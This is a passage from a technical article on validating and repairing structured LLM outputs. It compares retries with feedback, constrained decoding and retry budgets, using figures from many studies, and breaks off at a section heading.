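Detailed feedback clearly raised accuracy here. The comparison is somewhat unfair to blind retries, because the model ran at temperature 0, where it mostly repeats its previous output. Tool calls also suit detailed feedback, since a call that lacks a required argument is both invalid and wrong, and making it valid often makes it correct.

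The loop never retried wrong calls that passed validation. In the main runs, these made up 22 of the 85 wrong calls on DICE-BENCH and 11 of the 84 on BFCL. The method was also less helpful for a better model. On BFCL, it raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy only from 84.0% to 86.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Accuracy before and after repair

Few published studies score content before and after a format repair, and none seems to do so for JSON records extracted from documents. Besides the work on tool calls, the best evidence comes from programming and formal mathematics, where a compiler is the validator.

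*HELIOS* (2026) uses models to turn compiled programs back into source code, then tests whether the code works. *Sage* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) translate mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language. Lean's compiler checks that a statement is well formed but can't check whether it means the same as the original, so both studies use language models to judge the meaning. The table shows results without and with compiler feedback. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

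| Task and model | Compiles | Compiles and is right | Compiles but is wrong | Right among those that compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.2% → 94.9% | 49.2% → 53.2% | 36.0% → 41.7% | 58% → 56% |
| Source code, GPT-4.1 Mini | 89.6% → 96.5% | 50.3% → 55.9% | 39.3% → 40.6% | 56% → 58% |
| Competition problems with proofs, Qwen3.6-27B | 73.0% → 96.0% | 54.3% → 74.3% | 18.7% → 21.7% | 74% → 77% |
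| Competition problems without proofs, Qwen3.6-27B | 62.0% → 95.7% | 29.7% → 42.7% | 32.3% → 53.0% | 48% → 45% |
| Textbook statements, GPT-5.2 | 23.8% → 89.4% | 19.8% → 55.9% | 4.0% → 33.5% | 83% → 63% |

In every row, feedback produced more correct outputs and more wrong outputs that compile. Accuracy among outputs that compile changed little in four rows and fell sharply for GPT-5.2. This resembles the earlier calculation, in which repairing the form of rejected outputs let them pass with their errors uncorrected.

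Whether feedback is worthwhile depends on what would otherwise happen to the failures. For GPT-5.2, feedback turned 149 statements that didn't compile into 82 right ones and 67 wrong ones, after subtracting the few that got worse. A team that would have discarded the failures gains 82 right statements, while one that would have given them to a mathematician saves a lot of work but has 67 more errors that nobody is looking for.

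The count of wrong statements is somewhat too high, because the judges also rejected some faithful translations. When people reviewed the rejections for a version of the agent with more tools, they confirmed 54 of 67 as real errors. In one of these errors, the original statement says that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the translation also covers the set containing only the zero matrix, for which the statement is false.

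Hirtz and colleagues say that feedback from the compiler alone often leads a model to drop or trivialize the conditions of a theorem. So they added a judge that comments on the statement's meaning, and retried until the statement compiled and passed the judge. On problems with proofs, the share of statements that compiled and passed this judge rose from 73.3% to 96.3%. Under an independent judge, it rose only from 74.3% to 76.3%, so most of what the model learned from the first judge's comments didn't carry over to the second. On problems without proofs, the independent judge's score rose more, from 42.7% to 50.3%. Feedback on content can therefore help, but the score from the judge that supplies the feedback is a poor measure of how much.

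Newer models make fewer errors that need repair. On the textbook statements, 94.3% of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 96.0% of Claude Opus 5.5's compiled on the first attempt. A model judge rejected 54 of the translations that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed those 54 and classified only 4 as translation errors, though 29 of the 54 were Opus's own translations.

### Keeping format repairs away from the content

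A program can make many format repairs itself. It can remove a code fence, change "qd" to "QD", replace BD with BID from a lookup table, or strip a prefix from a procedure code. These repairs need no retries and give the model no chance to change anything else.

If the model has to make the repair, the prompt can restrict it. A prompt in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tells a model to fix only the JSON of a multiple-choice question and to preserve the question, options and answer character for character. For the frequency in the hospital record, a message could combine that restriction with a list of permitted values:

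```
Field: frequency
Found: "BD"
Permitted: QD, BID, TID, QID, Q4H, Q6H, PRN, not_listed
Use not_listed if no other value matches the letter.
Leave every other field unchanged.
```

The last line also stops the model from correcting the dose. That is a reasonable tradeoff, because a loop shouldn't rely on the model to correct by chance an error that no rule detects. The dose needs its own check against the letter. If that check fails, the retry prompt should include the letter again and ask the model to reread it.

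The program should also keep earlier attempts in the conversation. In the tests on cloud templates, Claude 3.5 needed an average of 4.55 attempts when given the whole conversation and 5.41 when given only the latest template and error. Without the history, models often brought back errors they had already fixed.

Finally, the program can compare the rejected record with the accepted one, field by field. A change from BD to BID needs no attention, but a change is worth checking if the validator hadn't flagged that field, or if the field went from empty, false or "not stated" to a definite value. In these fields, the retry may have changed the content. The comparison doesn't show which value is right, but a person can check them against the source.

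## Constraining the format during generation instead of retrying

Constrained decoding makes most format repairs unnecessary. Switching to it from retries can reduce the number of calls, but it can also change how often the answers are right, because blocking invalid tokens favors different outputs than discarding invalid outputs does.

### Blocking one token at a time

At each step of generation, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software around it picks one. Constrained decoding adds three operations to each step:

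1. The software works out from the schema which tokens could still lead to a valid output, given the text so far.
2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks a token.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) calls the sum in the third step the feasible mass. When it is close to 1, the model would very likely have chosen a valid token anyway, so blocking the invalid ones changes almost nothing. When it is 0.01, the software has to choose among tokens that together had a 1% chance of being chosen.

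In one of their examples, the model has to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 for *x*, with a schema that has room only for the answer. The model would have started with words, but the schema made it write an opening brace, the key and then a value, with no working in between. It answered 27, which is the value of 2*x* − 1. When it first worked through the problem in ordinary text, it correctly answered 14.

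### Why blocking and retrying select different outputs

Suppose somebody asks for a meeting of an hour and a half, and the duration field must hold a whole number of minutes. The model starts the field with "1" with probability 0.6 and usually continues to "1.5 hours", which is invalid. Only 10% of these outputs are valid, with a value of 1 or 15. The model starts with "9" with probability 0.4, and 90% of these outputs are "90", which is valid.

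| First token | Probability | Valid in the end | Share after blind retries | Share under blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1" | 0.6 | 10% | 14% | 60% |
| "9" | 0.4 | 90% | 86% | 40% |

Out of 1,000 free attempts, 60 are valid and start with "1", and 360 are valid and start with "9". Blind retries keep only these 420, so 14% of the accepted outputs start with "1". Constrained decoding can't block the "1", because a valid number such as 100 could start that way. It blocks the decimal point one step later, after the "1" is already written, so the model finishes with a number it would rarely have written otherwise. Blind retries return the right duration 86% of the time, compared with 40% for constrained decoding. If the software always picks the most probable token, constrained decoding always returns a wrong duration, while blind retries repeat "1.5 hours" until the retry budget runs out.

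The general rule follows from the third operation. Writing α for the feasible mass at each step, a valid output *x* ends up with these probabilities:

```
blind retries:   P(x) / P(valid)
blocking:        P(x) / (α1 × α2 × ... × αT)
```

Blind retries divide the probability of every valid output by the same number, here 0.42. Blocking divides by 0.1 for outputs that start with "1" and by 0.9 for those that start with "9", which gives the first group a ninefold advantage.

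*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes a family of methods, called grammar-aligned decoding, that try to remove this distortion by aiming for the first formula instead of the second. Doing this exactly is intractable because the software would have to know, at every token, how likely each continuation is to end up valid, so the methods approximate it by sampling, for example with Markov chain Monte Carlo. Even a perfect version would only reproduce the selection that blind retries make, including any tendency of the format rule to reject correct answers.

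Blocking a token does no harm when the likeliest permitted token leads to the same content. For example, if a model has read a price correctly and is about to put it in quotation marks, blocking the quotation mark leaves the first digit as the likeliest token, and the same price comes out as a number. In the earlier notation, *a* and *b* are both 1 because every output passes, so blocking can affect accuracy only by changing *p*.

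### More valid outputs and fewer right answers

Tam and colleagues started the current debate in 2024 with *Let Me Speak Freely?*, which reported that format requirements lowered accuracy. The clearest figures on harm come from Ray. He also tested the three small models discussed earlier (0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters) on the same problems with constrained decoding, using a schema with room only for the answer. Validity rose from 61.5% to 100%, but answer accuracy (which counts right answers even in broken JSON) fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The table converts the published rates into counts.

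| Of 1,000 outputs | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and right | 120 | 110 |
| Valid and wrong | 495 | 889 |
| Invalid, but the answer was right | 77 | 0 |
| Invalid and wrong | 308 | 1 |

The number of right answers that a program could use hardly changed, but the wrong-but-valid rate rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. Without enforcement, a loop would have detected 385 failures and could have retried them or sent them to a person. With enforcement, nearly all the failures had a valid format, so the loop would have accepted them.

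Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 20 points of answer accuracy, but SmolLM2-1.7B gained because its accuracy had been so low when only the prompt asked for JSON. On two-step arithmetic, answer accuracy across the three models fell from 32.2% to 5.3%, as one would expect when a small model has nowhere to write the first step. In a separate check, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

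Ray's second experiment is more alarming and harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid JSON with or without enforcement, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the software enforced the schema. All 104 faulty entries under enforcement had the wrong duration, and 102 of them had no other error. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo became a 180-minute entry, which a calendar would accept.

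The mechanism described above doesn't easily explain this loss. If the model already wrote valid entries every time, the schema had almost nothing to block, so something else must have changed. The software may have imposed a key order or spacing that the validator ignores, or it may have a bug. Ray found that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which of two programs ran it, and one of them needed a patch before it worked. The calendar result is therefore a good reason to test the exact software that will run in production, but weak evidence that schemas make models misread durations.

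### Gains from prices that became numbers

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) reports the opposite effect. Chavan tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt, filling in a schema or calling a function. The table shows results with XGrammar, one of the two programs Chavan used for blocking.

| Model | Valid without blocking | Content score without | Content score with |
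|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.9% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All outputs were valid with blocking. With Outlines, the other program, Llama 1B scored 0.929.

Chavan designed only 14 tasks, by hand, so each is worth 0.071. Both Llama models failed the schema on three tasks, worth 0.214, and gained 0.215 and 0.214. Qwen3 0.6B and Phi-4-mini failed it on one and gained 0.072 and 0.071. The whole gain therefore seems to come from invalid outputs that had scored zero for content and got full marks once they were valid. For example, two models had written the prices on the receipt as "4.98" or "$4.98" in quotation marks, and their score rose from 0 to 1 when blocking forced them to write numbers. This helps any program that reads the receipt, but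 a line of code that converts text to numbers would have helped it in the same way.

Blocking didn't help when a model got the task itself wrong. One task required two function calls, a web search and an email. Qwen3 0.6B left out the email with and without blocking, and the schema accepted this because it required only one call. Llama 1B made both calls under XGrammar and earned full marks even though the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", because the score checked only that each call had its parameters.

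### Tool calls and the option of calling nothing

Two studies of tool calling distinguish between fixing the format of calls and improving the decisions behind them. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested three models on a public benchmark of function calls. Enforcing the schema raised the share of valid calls from Qwen3-8B from 84.5% to 100%, but raised the share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B already wrote valid calls every time, so their accuracy didn't change, as expected when there are no format errors to fix.

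Verma thinks Qwen's gain probably came from calls that were already right but badly formatted, but says the data can't prove it. If no correct call became wrong, about 35% of the repaired calls were correct, compared with 61.5% of the calls that had been valid from the start. Accuracy among valid calls therefore fell to 57.5%, and the wrong-but-valid rate rose from 32.5% to 42.5%. Repairs after an error message can have the same effect, as an earlier section showed.

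In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) looked at what happens when the right decision is to call no tool. Lee gave three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters 200 requests that one of ten listed tools could handle and 200 that none could, in English and in Korean. Under constrained decoding, the model could write only one of the ten tool names or "None".

Enforcing the format improved the choice of tool for every model in both languages, compared with free answers of up to 256 tokens. But the share of requests on which the model correctly declined fell clearly in four of the six combinations of model and language, including by 29.5 points for the smallest model in English, and didn't clearly rise in any. "None" was always available, as were the escape values that small models left unused under constrained decoding.

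Constrained decoding both blocks tokens and cuts answers short, so Lee also tested a third condition that stopped the free answer at the end of its first line. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered correct refusals by 20.0 points and blocking tokens then raised them by 19.5, so comparing only the free and constrained answers would have shown almost no effect. For the largest model in English, stopping early accounted for 53.7 of the 59.6 points gained in choosing tools.

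Compared with the shortened answers, blocking turned 698 wrong answers into correct refusals. In 545 of these cases, the earlier output contained no readable answer. Lee concludes that blocking makes outputs readable without improving the model's judgment, which fits Verma's results.

### A forced diagnosis that blamed the format

Some loops ask the model to diagnose its own failure before it tries again. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, tested whether a fixed structure improves these diagnoses. Qwen3-8B answered questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with up to five attempts per question. After a failure, one version wrote a free-text reflection. The other used constrained decoding to produce a record with one of five error types, such as a missed paragraph or a false inference, and a rule for correcting the error.

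The structured version answered 38% of 100 questions correctly, and the free version answered 50%. In 96 of its first diagnoses, the model chose the error type for a correct answer in the wrong format. In 58 cases, it repeated that diagnosis through every attempt. Every diagnosis was valid, but most contained nothing the next attempt could use.

The drop in accuracy is only borderline significant (*p* = .059). Zhou had also chosen 55 of the questions because the free version had solved them after an initial failure, which favors that version. Zhou attributes the result to the effort of satisfying the format. A simpler explanation is that the list offered an easy choice. Some answers may also have actually failed on format, since Zhou says the system compared answers with the reference by strict text matching. Whatever the cause, a team that wants its loop to record error types could ask for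 the free diagnosis first and classify it afterwards.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how the baseline is scored. Ray's 19.7% includes right answers in broken JSON, while Chavan's content score apparently gives such answers nothing. Under Chavan's scoring, Ray's arithmetic result changes direction. Answers that were both right and valid rose from 3.3% to 5.3%, because few right answers had been in valid JSON before. They also rose in boolean logic, from 27.2% to 33.3%, but fell from 29.0% to 16.5% in object tracking, where nearly all outputs were already valid. A team that can recover answers from broken JSON with a few lines of code should count them in its baseline. Otherwise it would credit blocking with answers it could have recovered anyway.

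The task matters as well. Turning "4.98" into 4.98 needs no reasoning, and the permitted token carries the same content as the blocked one. In a mathematics problem, the blocked tokens may be the working that leads to the answer. Tightening a field can make this worse. Reddy and colleagues required the answer to a word problem to be an integer instead of text, and a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 63.0%. (Their main results give 73.2% for that model with the looser field, so the true drop may be nearer 10 points.)

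The prompt also has to describe the format. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on school mathematics. Compared with a prompt that asked for JSON, constrained decoding raised Llama's share of right and valid answers from 44.4% to 52.5% and lowered Qwen's from 74.3% to 32.8%. But the prompts in the constrained runs contained no format instructions. Lee and colleagues left that combination out of their study because it produces incoherent output, so these figures mostly show what happens when a developer enforces a schema without describing it in the prompt. Gemma may have needed only a small fix. When the prompt asked for JSON, it got 88.4% of the problems right but put every answer in a code fence. Removing the fences would have made those answers valid, while constrained decoding gave right and valid answers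 to 15.3% of the problems.

Three studies tried to separate the accuracy lost by asking for a format from the accuracy lost by enforcing it. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points. Right answers in broken formats count as correct if the study counted them that way.

| Study | Open-weight models | Asking for the format | Enforcing it as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Six, 3B to 32B, four formats | −3.9 on average | −1.6 on average |
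| Reddy and colleagues | Six, 1B to 14B, JSON | −5.2 to −0.2 | −27.6 to −9.4 |
| Verma | Three, 8B to 20B, JSON | −3.4 to +5.7 | −25.3 to −1.2 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the prompt causes most of the loss, while the other two papers attribute it to the blocking. The first two papers both included a field for the model's steps, so a lack of room for working can't explain their conflict. Scoring may explain some of it. Lee and colleagues found that an automatic scorer often missed right answers to competition problems when they came in JSON or another markup. Replacing it with a model judge cut the average loss on those problems from 10.1 points to 6.6. Differences between models can't fully explain the results either, because Llama 3.1 8B lost the least from enforcement in Reddy and colleagues' tests (9.4 points) and the most in Verma's (25.3). The schema, the task and the software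 evidently matter too, so a published figure is a poor guide to what another team's system will lose.

Enforcing the format can increase the number of usable answers even when it lowers accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it raised validity from 55.7% to 92.2% while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. If right and wrong answers were equally likely to be valid, the share that were both right and valid rose from about 32% to 51%.

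Better models have less to gain or lose from an enforced format. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, all of which already have successors, lost little or nothing with enforced JSON. Grok and GPT-5.4 nano improved on logic puzzles, apparently because the field for reasoning made them work through the clues in order. But this robustness may not extend beyond JSON. When the software enforced XML on mathematics problems, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points because it wrote phrases like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers. Its predecessor, GPT-5 nano, didn't have this problem with the same prompt.

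### Reasoning first and packaging the answer afterwards

If the format interferes with the reasoning, the obvious remedy is to let the model answer freely and format the answer afterwards. Lee and colleagues tested this with two calls, mentioning the format only in the second. Compared with a single call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened in 2. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before a single structured answer improved accuracy in 43 combinations but worsened it in 11.

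Reddy and colleagues added constrained decoding to the second call. On competition mathematics, this recovered part of what enforcement had cost:

| Model | Free answer | Enforced in one call | Free draft, then enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

With the same total number of tokens, a 1-billion-parameter model got 15.8% right with a draft and 6.4% without, so the improvement didn't come only from generating more text. On a single fast processor, the second call added 13% to the running time for the 7-billion-parameter model and 36% for the smallest one. With a commercial provider, drafting first requires another request, and Lee and colleagues estimate that two calls use about twice as many tokens.

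Using a second call to package a draft answer as JSON introduces errors. In four models with up to 7 billion parameters, the second call kept the right answer in 73% to 84% of correct drafts and corrected at most 3.3% of wrong ones. That is a large loss for a copying step, and it is often avoidable. If the result is a single value, a developer can prompt the model to end with a line such as "Answer: 14" and have a program copy the value into the JSON.

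Another option uses a single call, with a field for the working before the answer. In a small test by Ray with four models, this got 36.5% of answers right, compared with 26.8% for a schema with only an answer and 40.7% for reasoning first and formatting the answer afterwards. The working field may be unnecessary for plain extraction from a document, where there is little to work out. Lee and colleagues expect smaller losses on such tasks but did not test them.

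A record with many fields usually needs a second call. Its schema should include an escape value for anything the draft left open, and a program can check that every number and name in the record also appears in the draft. This check catches values introduced in the second call, but it misses errors in the draft itself and intermediate figures, like 27, placed in the answer field. If the check fails, the loop needs to repeat only the second call, on the same draft.

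## Deciding how many retries to allow

Constrained decoding can't make figures add up, make a cited paper exist or make a program pass its tests. Loops still retry when these checks fail, so someone has to set a limit. Spring AI allows three attempts by default, and Deep Academic Survey allows six. With blind retries on a single input, a pass on the tenth attempt is as trustworthy as a pass on the first, as an earlier section showed, but in a batch of inputs that differ in difficulty, later passes are less trustworthy.

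### Eighty easy inputs and twenty hard ones

Suppose a batch has 80 easy inputs, which the model gets right on 90% of attempts, and 20 hard ones, which it gets right on 5%. The validator passes every right output and 20% of wrong ones, and the loop retries without giving the model feedback on the failure.

| Attempts allowed | Right outputs delivered | Wrong outputs delivered | Inputs left | Right share of the last attempt's passes | Right minus wrong |
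|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 93% | 67.6 |
| 2 | 79.5 | 8.4 | 12.1 | 68% | 71.1 |
| 3 | 80.6 | 10.6 | 8.8 | 32% | 69.9 |
| 4 | 81.0 | 12.3 | 6.7 | 22% | 68.7 |
| Unlimited | 82.4 | 17.6 | 0 | falls to 21% | 64.9 |

The model and the validator stay the same on every attempt, but the mix of inputs changes. Most easy inputs pass on the first attempt, so hard ones make up 70% of those left after one attempt and 96% after two. The model is so rarely right on hard inputs that 79% of their passes are false, compared with 2% for easy inputs. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves more generally that if a checker accepts a fixed share of wrong answers, a pass is more likely to be false when the model is less able to solve the problem.

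In the last column, delivering a wrong output counts against the total as much as delivering a correct one counts toward it, and an input with no output counts as zero. Under these assumptions, allowing two attempts is better than allowing one or an unlimited number.

For other costs, let *c* be the cost of a wrong delivery divided by the value of a right one. Ignoring the price of the calls, another attempt is worth making if more than *c*/(1 + *c*) of the outputs that pass on that attempt are right. When a wrong delivery costs four times what a right one earns, the threshold is 80% and the loop should stop after one attempt. When *c* is above 13.5, even the first attempt loses more than it earns.

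Real inputs can vary in difficulty at least this much. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average success rate per attempt is 27% across 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. Using the rate measured for each problem, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

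### Programs that passed weak tests

The fullest evidence on retry budgets comes from programming. In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues used the unit tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, as the validator. They then judged which programs were actually correct using HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same problems. They drew at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

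One problem requires a program that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote one that also cut off everything after the decimal point, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Retrying cannot raise a model's accuracy above the share of its passing programs that are correct. This limit was lower for weaker models, and many of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, however many programs they wrote. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong.

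Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each false pass. With a penalty of 4, the best budget was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even if model calls were free. With a large enough penalty, the best budget was zero. With small penalties, the models differed more. Extra attempts made false passes much more common for Llama 3.1 70B, but increased them only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, whose best budgets could be much larger. The researchers found no explanation for the difference.

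They also fitted a model with easy and hard problems, like the example above, to Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In the fitted model, 58% of problems are easy and the rest are hard. Programs are correct 87% of the time on easy problems and 13% of the time on hard ones, and the tests pass a quarter of incorrect programs. These figures imply that the share of passing programs that are correct is 84% on the first attempt, 58% on the second and 42% on the third. The best limit was three attempts or fewer when the harm from a false pass was between 0.7 and 2 times the benefit of a correct program.

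In separate runs, the researchers also asked for a naming style, short lines and functions, or a comment on every line. For every model, false passes (programs that passed only the original tests) broke these instructions more often than correct programs did. A rule on naming would therefore have rejected false passes more often than correct programs, which supports the earlier argument that careless form can go with careless content.

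The study has several limits, most of them stated in the paper. It covers only programming tasks with human-written tests, which never rejected a correct program. Tests written by a model might reject correct programs as well as pass wrong ones. The researchers did not try retries with feedback or ways of making the samples more varied, and the models may have seen the benchmarks in training. Current models are far better than GPT-4o, so the specific retry budgets are out of date. The ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any model paired with a validator that sometimes passes wrong outputs.

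Iyengar has since replicated the link between accuracy and false passes on both benchmarks and on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, but measured the share of wrong programs that pass. That share rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o in the earlier comparison. The share of passing programs that are wrong, which determines the ceiling, falls with ability. Both trends are possible because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. For example, if Vicuna-7B's rate applied to a model that is right 10% of the time, and GPT-4o's to one that is right 85% of the time, about 12% of the weaker model's passes would be wrong, compared with 5% of the stronger model's.

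### How many repairs still add passes

Feedback retries may need a different limit, because each attempt builds on the last. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma-4 31B, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-4o mini in five programming workflows, one of them in two versions, and allowed up to ten repairs. The table shows the percentage by which each repair raised the number of completed tasks, averaged over the models.

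| Workflow | 1st repair | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, plain chat | 266.7 | 92.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| Writing tests, specialized tool | 14.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Writing code, two cooperating agents | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Writing code, tests in the first prompt | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Writing code, tests only in the feedback | 871.4 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
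| Translating code | 31.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The first three or four repairs produced most of the gains, and repairs after the fifth to seventh added almost nothing. In the two rows that differ only in where the tests appeared, one repair multiplied completed tasks nearly tenfold when the tests' requirements first appeared in an error message, but added 4.6% when the first prompt already included the tests. Stating the validator's rules in the first prompt can therefore save an attempt.

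These figures measure passes, mostly on the tools' own tests. Kiecker and colleagues say such checks may miss errors of meaning, so the gains from later repairs may include a growing share of false passes. For the code translator, they ran the full held-out test suite after every repair, and the gains also nearly stopped after the first. They ran most configurations only once and used inexpensive models, and stronger models may need fewer repairs.

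### Repairs that damage right outputs

A blind retry replaces an output, but a repair edits it and can break something that was right. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe this with two probabilities. A repair turns a wrong output into a right one with probability α, and a right output into a wrong one with probability β. If *q* is the probability that the current output is right, another repair changes it by (1 − *q*)α − *q*β. This is positive only while

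```
q < α / (α + β)
```

Suppose a repair fixes 30% of wrong outputs and damages 10% of right ones. The threshold is then 75%, so if 90% of outputs start out right, repairing all of them lowers the share to 84%, and a second repair lowers it to 80%. In the paper's measurements, β was as high as 0.94.

The validator's verdict changes *q*. With the loosely related format check from the earlier section, only 35 of 155 rejected outputs were right, so *q* after a rejection is 23% and a repair should help. The rule that failed honest but awkward answers rejected 310 outputs, of which 280 were right, so *q* is 90%. In that case, a repair that might change the content would do more harm than good.

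The pass rate can rise while accuracy falls. In the example, accuracy falls from 84% to 80% between the first and second repair. Suppose the validator passes 95% of right outputs after either repair, but the second repair raises the share of wrong outputs that pass from 60% to 90%. The overall pass rate then rises from 89% to 94%.

On a deliberately difficult version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rule of Wu and colleagues made 0.72 repairs on average and ended with 60.6 percentage points more right answers than a fixed five rounds of repair. The rule would have improved less on a loop that stops at the first pass. Their method estimates *q* by running a noisy verifier several times on the same output, which wouldn't work with a deterministic validator because it would return the same verdict each time. The threshold still applies, but a team has to estimate α and β by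 labelling outputs before and after repair. Wu and colleagues used at most 300 labelled pairs.

### Picking the highest score out of many

Some systems give each output a score instead of a pass or fail. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) defines best-of-*n* selection as drawing *n* outputs and returning the one with the highest score. Iyengar shows that this differs from retrying until a pass because, as *n* grows, its accuracy approaches that of the highest-scoring outputs, which may be better or worse than the average among accepted outputs.

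Suppose a scorer counts the working citations in a draft, and one draft in a hundred contains a long reference list copied from elsewhere, which gives it a higher score than all the others. If every draft passes a simple citation rule, a loop that stops at the first pass returns a padded draft 1% of the time. Picking the best of 5 drafts returns one 5% of the time, and picking the best of 100 returns one 63% of the time.

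Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, found a case where choosing from more attempts gave worse results. The model GLM-4.7 wrote programs that look for recurring patterns in DNA. A quick test scored each program on 15 synthetic datasets, and a separate benchmark used 53 real genomic datasets. Across most of the 114 independently written programs, higher quick-test scores went with higher benchmark scores. But the program with the highest quick-test score was defective and did badly on real data. The more programs Smith drew from this pool before picking the one with the highest quick-test score, the worse the chosen program did on average. In a second pool, which had no such program, drawing more programs improved the result until it levelled off.

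A single program caused the decline, so the experiment shows that selection alone can favour a defective output, but not how often this happens. Smith's repair loops had a similar problem. In one run, the quick score kept rising while the score on real data, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699. The independently written program that did best on real data, at 0.876, had only a middling quick score.

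Best-of-*n* can work even when the scorer is inaccurate. Wahi points out that a scorer that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them correctly. The harmful errors are those that put a bad output first, and a larger sample is more likely to include a rare error of this kind. A team can check for these errors by labelling the highest-scoring outputs separately from those that merely score well. If the highest-scoring outputs are less accurate, the system should accept any output above a threshold instead of always taking the top one.

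### Checks that almost never pass a wrong output

With a check that has no false passes, the argument for small budgets disappears. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of a proof checker. If it accepts a proof, the proof is correct, so the only reasons to stop are time and money. In the batch of 100 inputs, such a check would deliver 73 right outputs after one attempt, 88 after ten and 98.5 after fifty, with no wrong ones. (The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may not mean the same as the original problem, as with the Lean translations in an earlier section.)

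The possible gain from retrying is large. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually produced at least one right answer for 98% of the MATH problems, but choosing its most common answer succeeded on only about 43%. A check that passed every right answer and no wrong ones could have reached 98%.

A nearly perfect check needs more care on very hard inputs, because most of the outputs it passes there can be wrong. If a check passes every right output and one in a thousand wrong ones, 98% of the outputs it passes are right when the model is right 5% of the time. That share falls to 9% when the model is right once in ten thousand attempts. Allowing more retries is safe only on inputs where the model's chance of being right is much higher than the check's chance of passing a wrong output.

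False passes can do less harm when fewer attempts are allowed. Iyengar proves that, with *N* attempts, an imperfect check lowers the share of right deliveries by at most *N* times the average rate at which it accepts wrong outputs, compared with a check that accepts no wrong outputs but rejects right ones equally often. If the imperfect check accepts wrong outputs at an average rate of 2%, three attempts lose at most 6 percentage points of right deliveries.

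False rejections usually add attempts without reducing accuracy. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a standard scoring program for GSM8K that looks for the words "The answer is" followed by a number, and so marks many right answers wrong. A retry loop that used this rule and never passed a wrong answer would only need more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues note that a check may reject every right answer to a problem, but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. It does happen when a check requires a field whose value is missing from the document, and then no number of retries can help.

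### Checking before the output is finished

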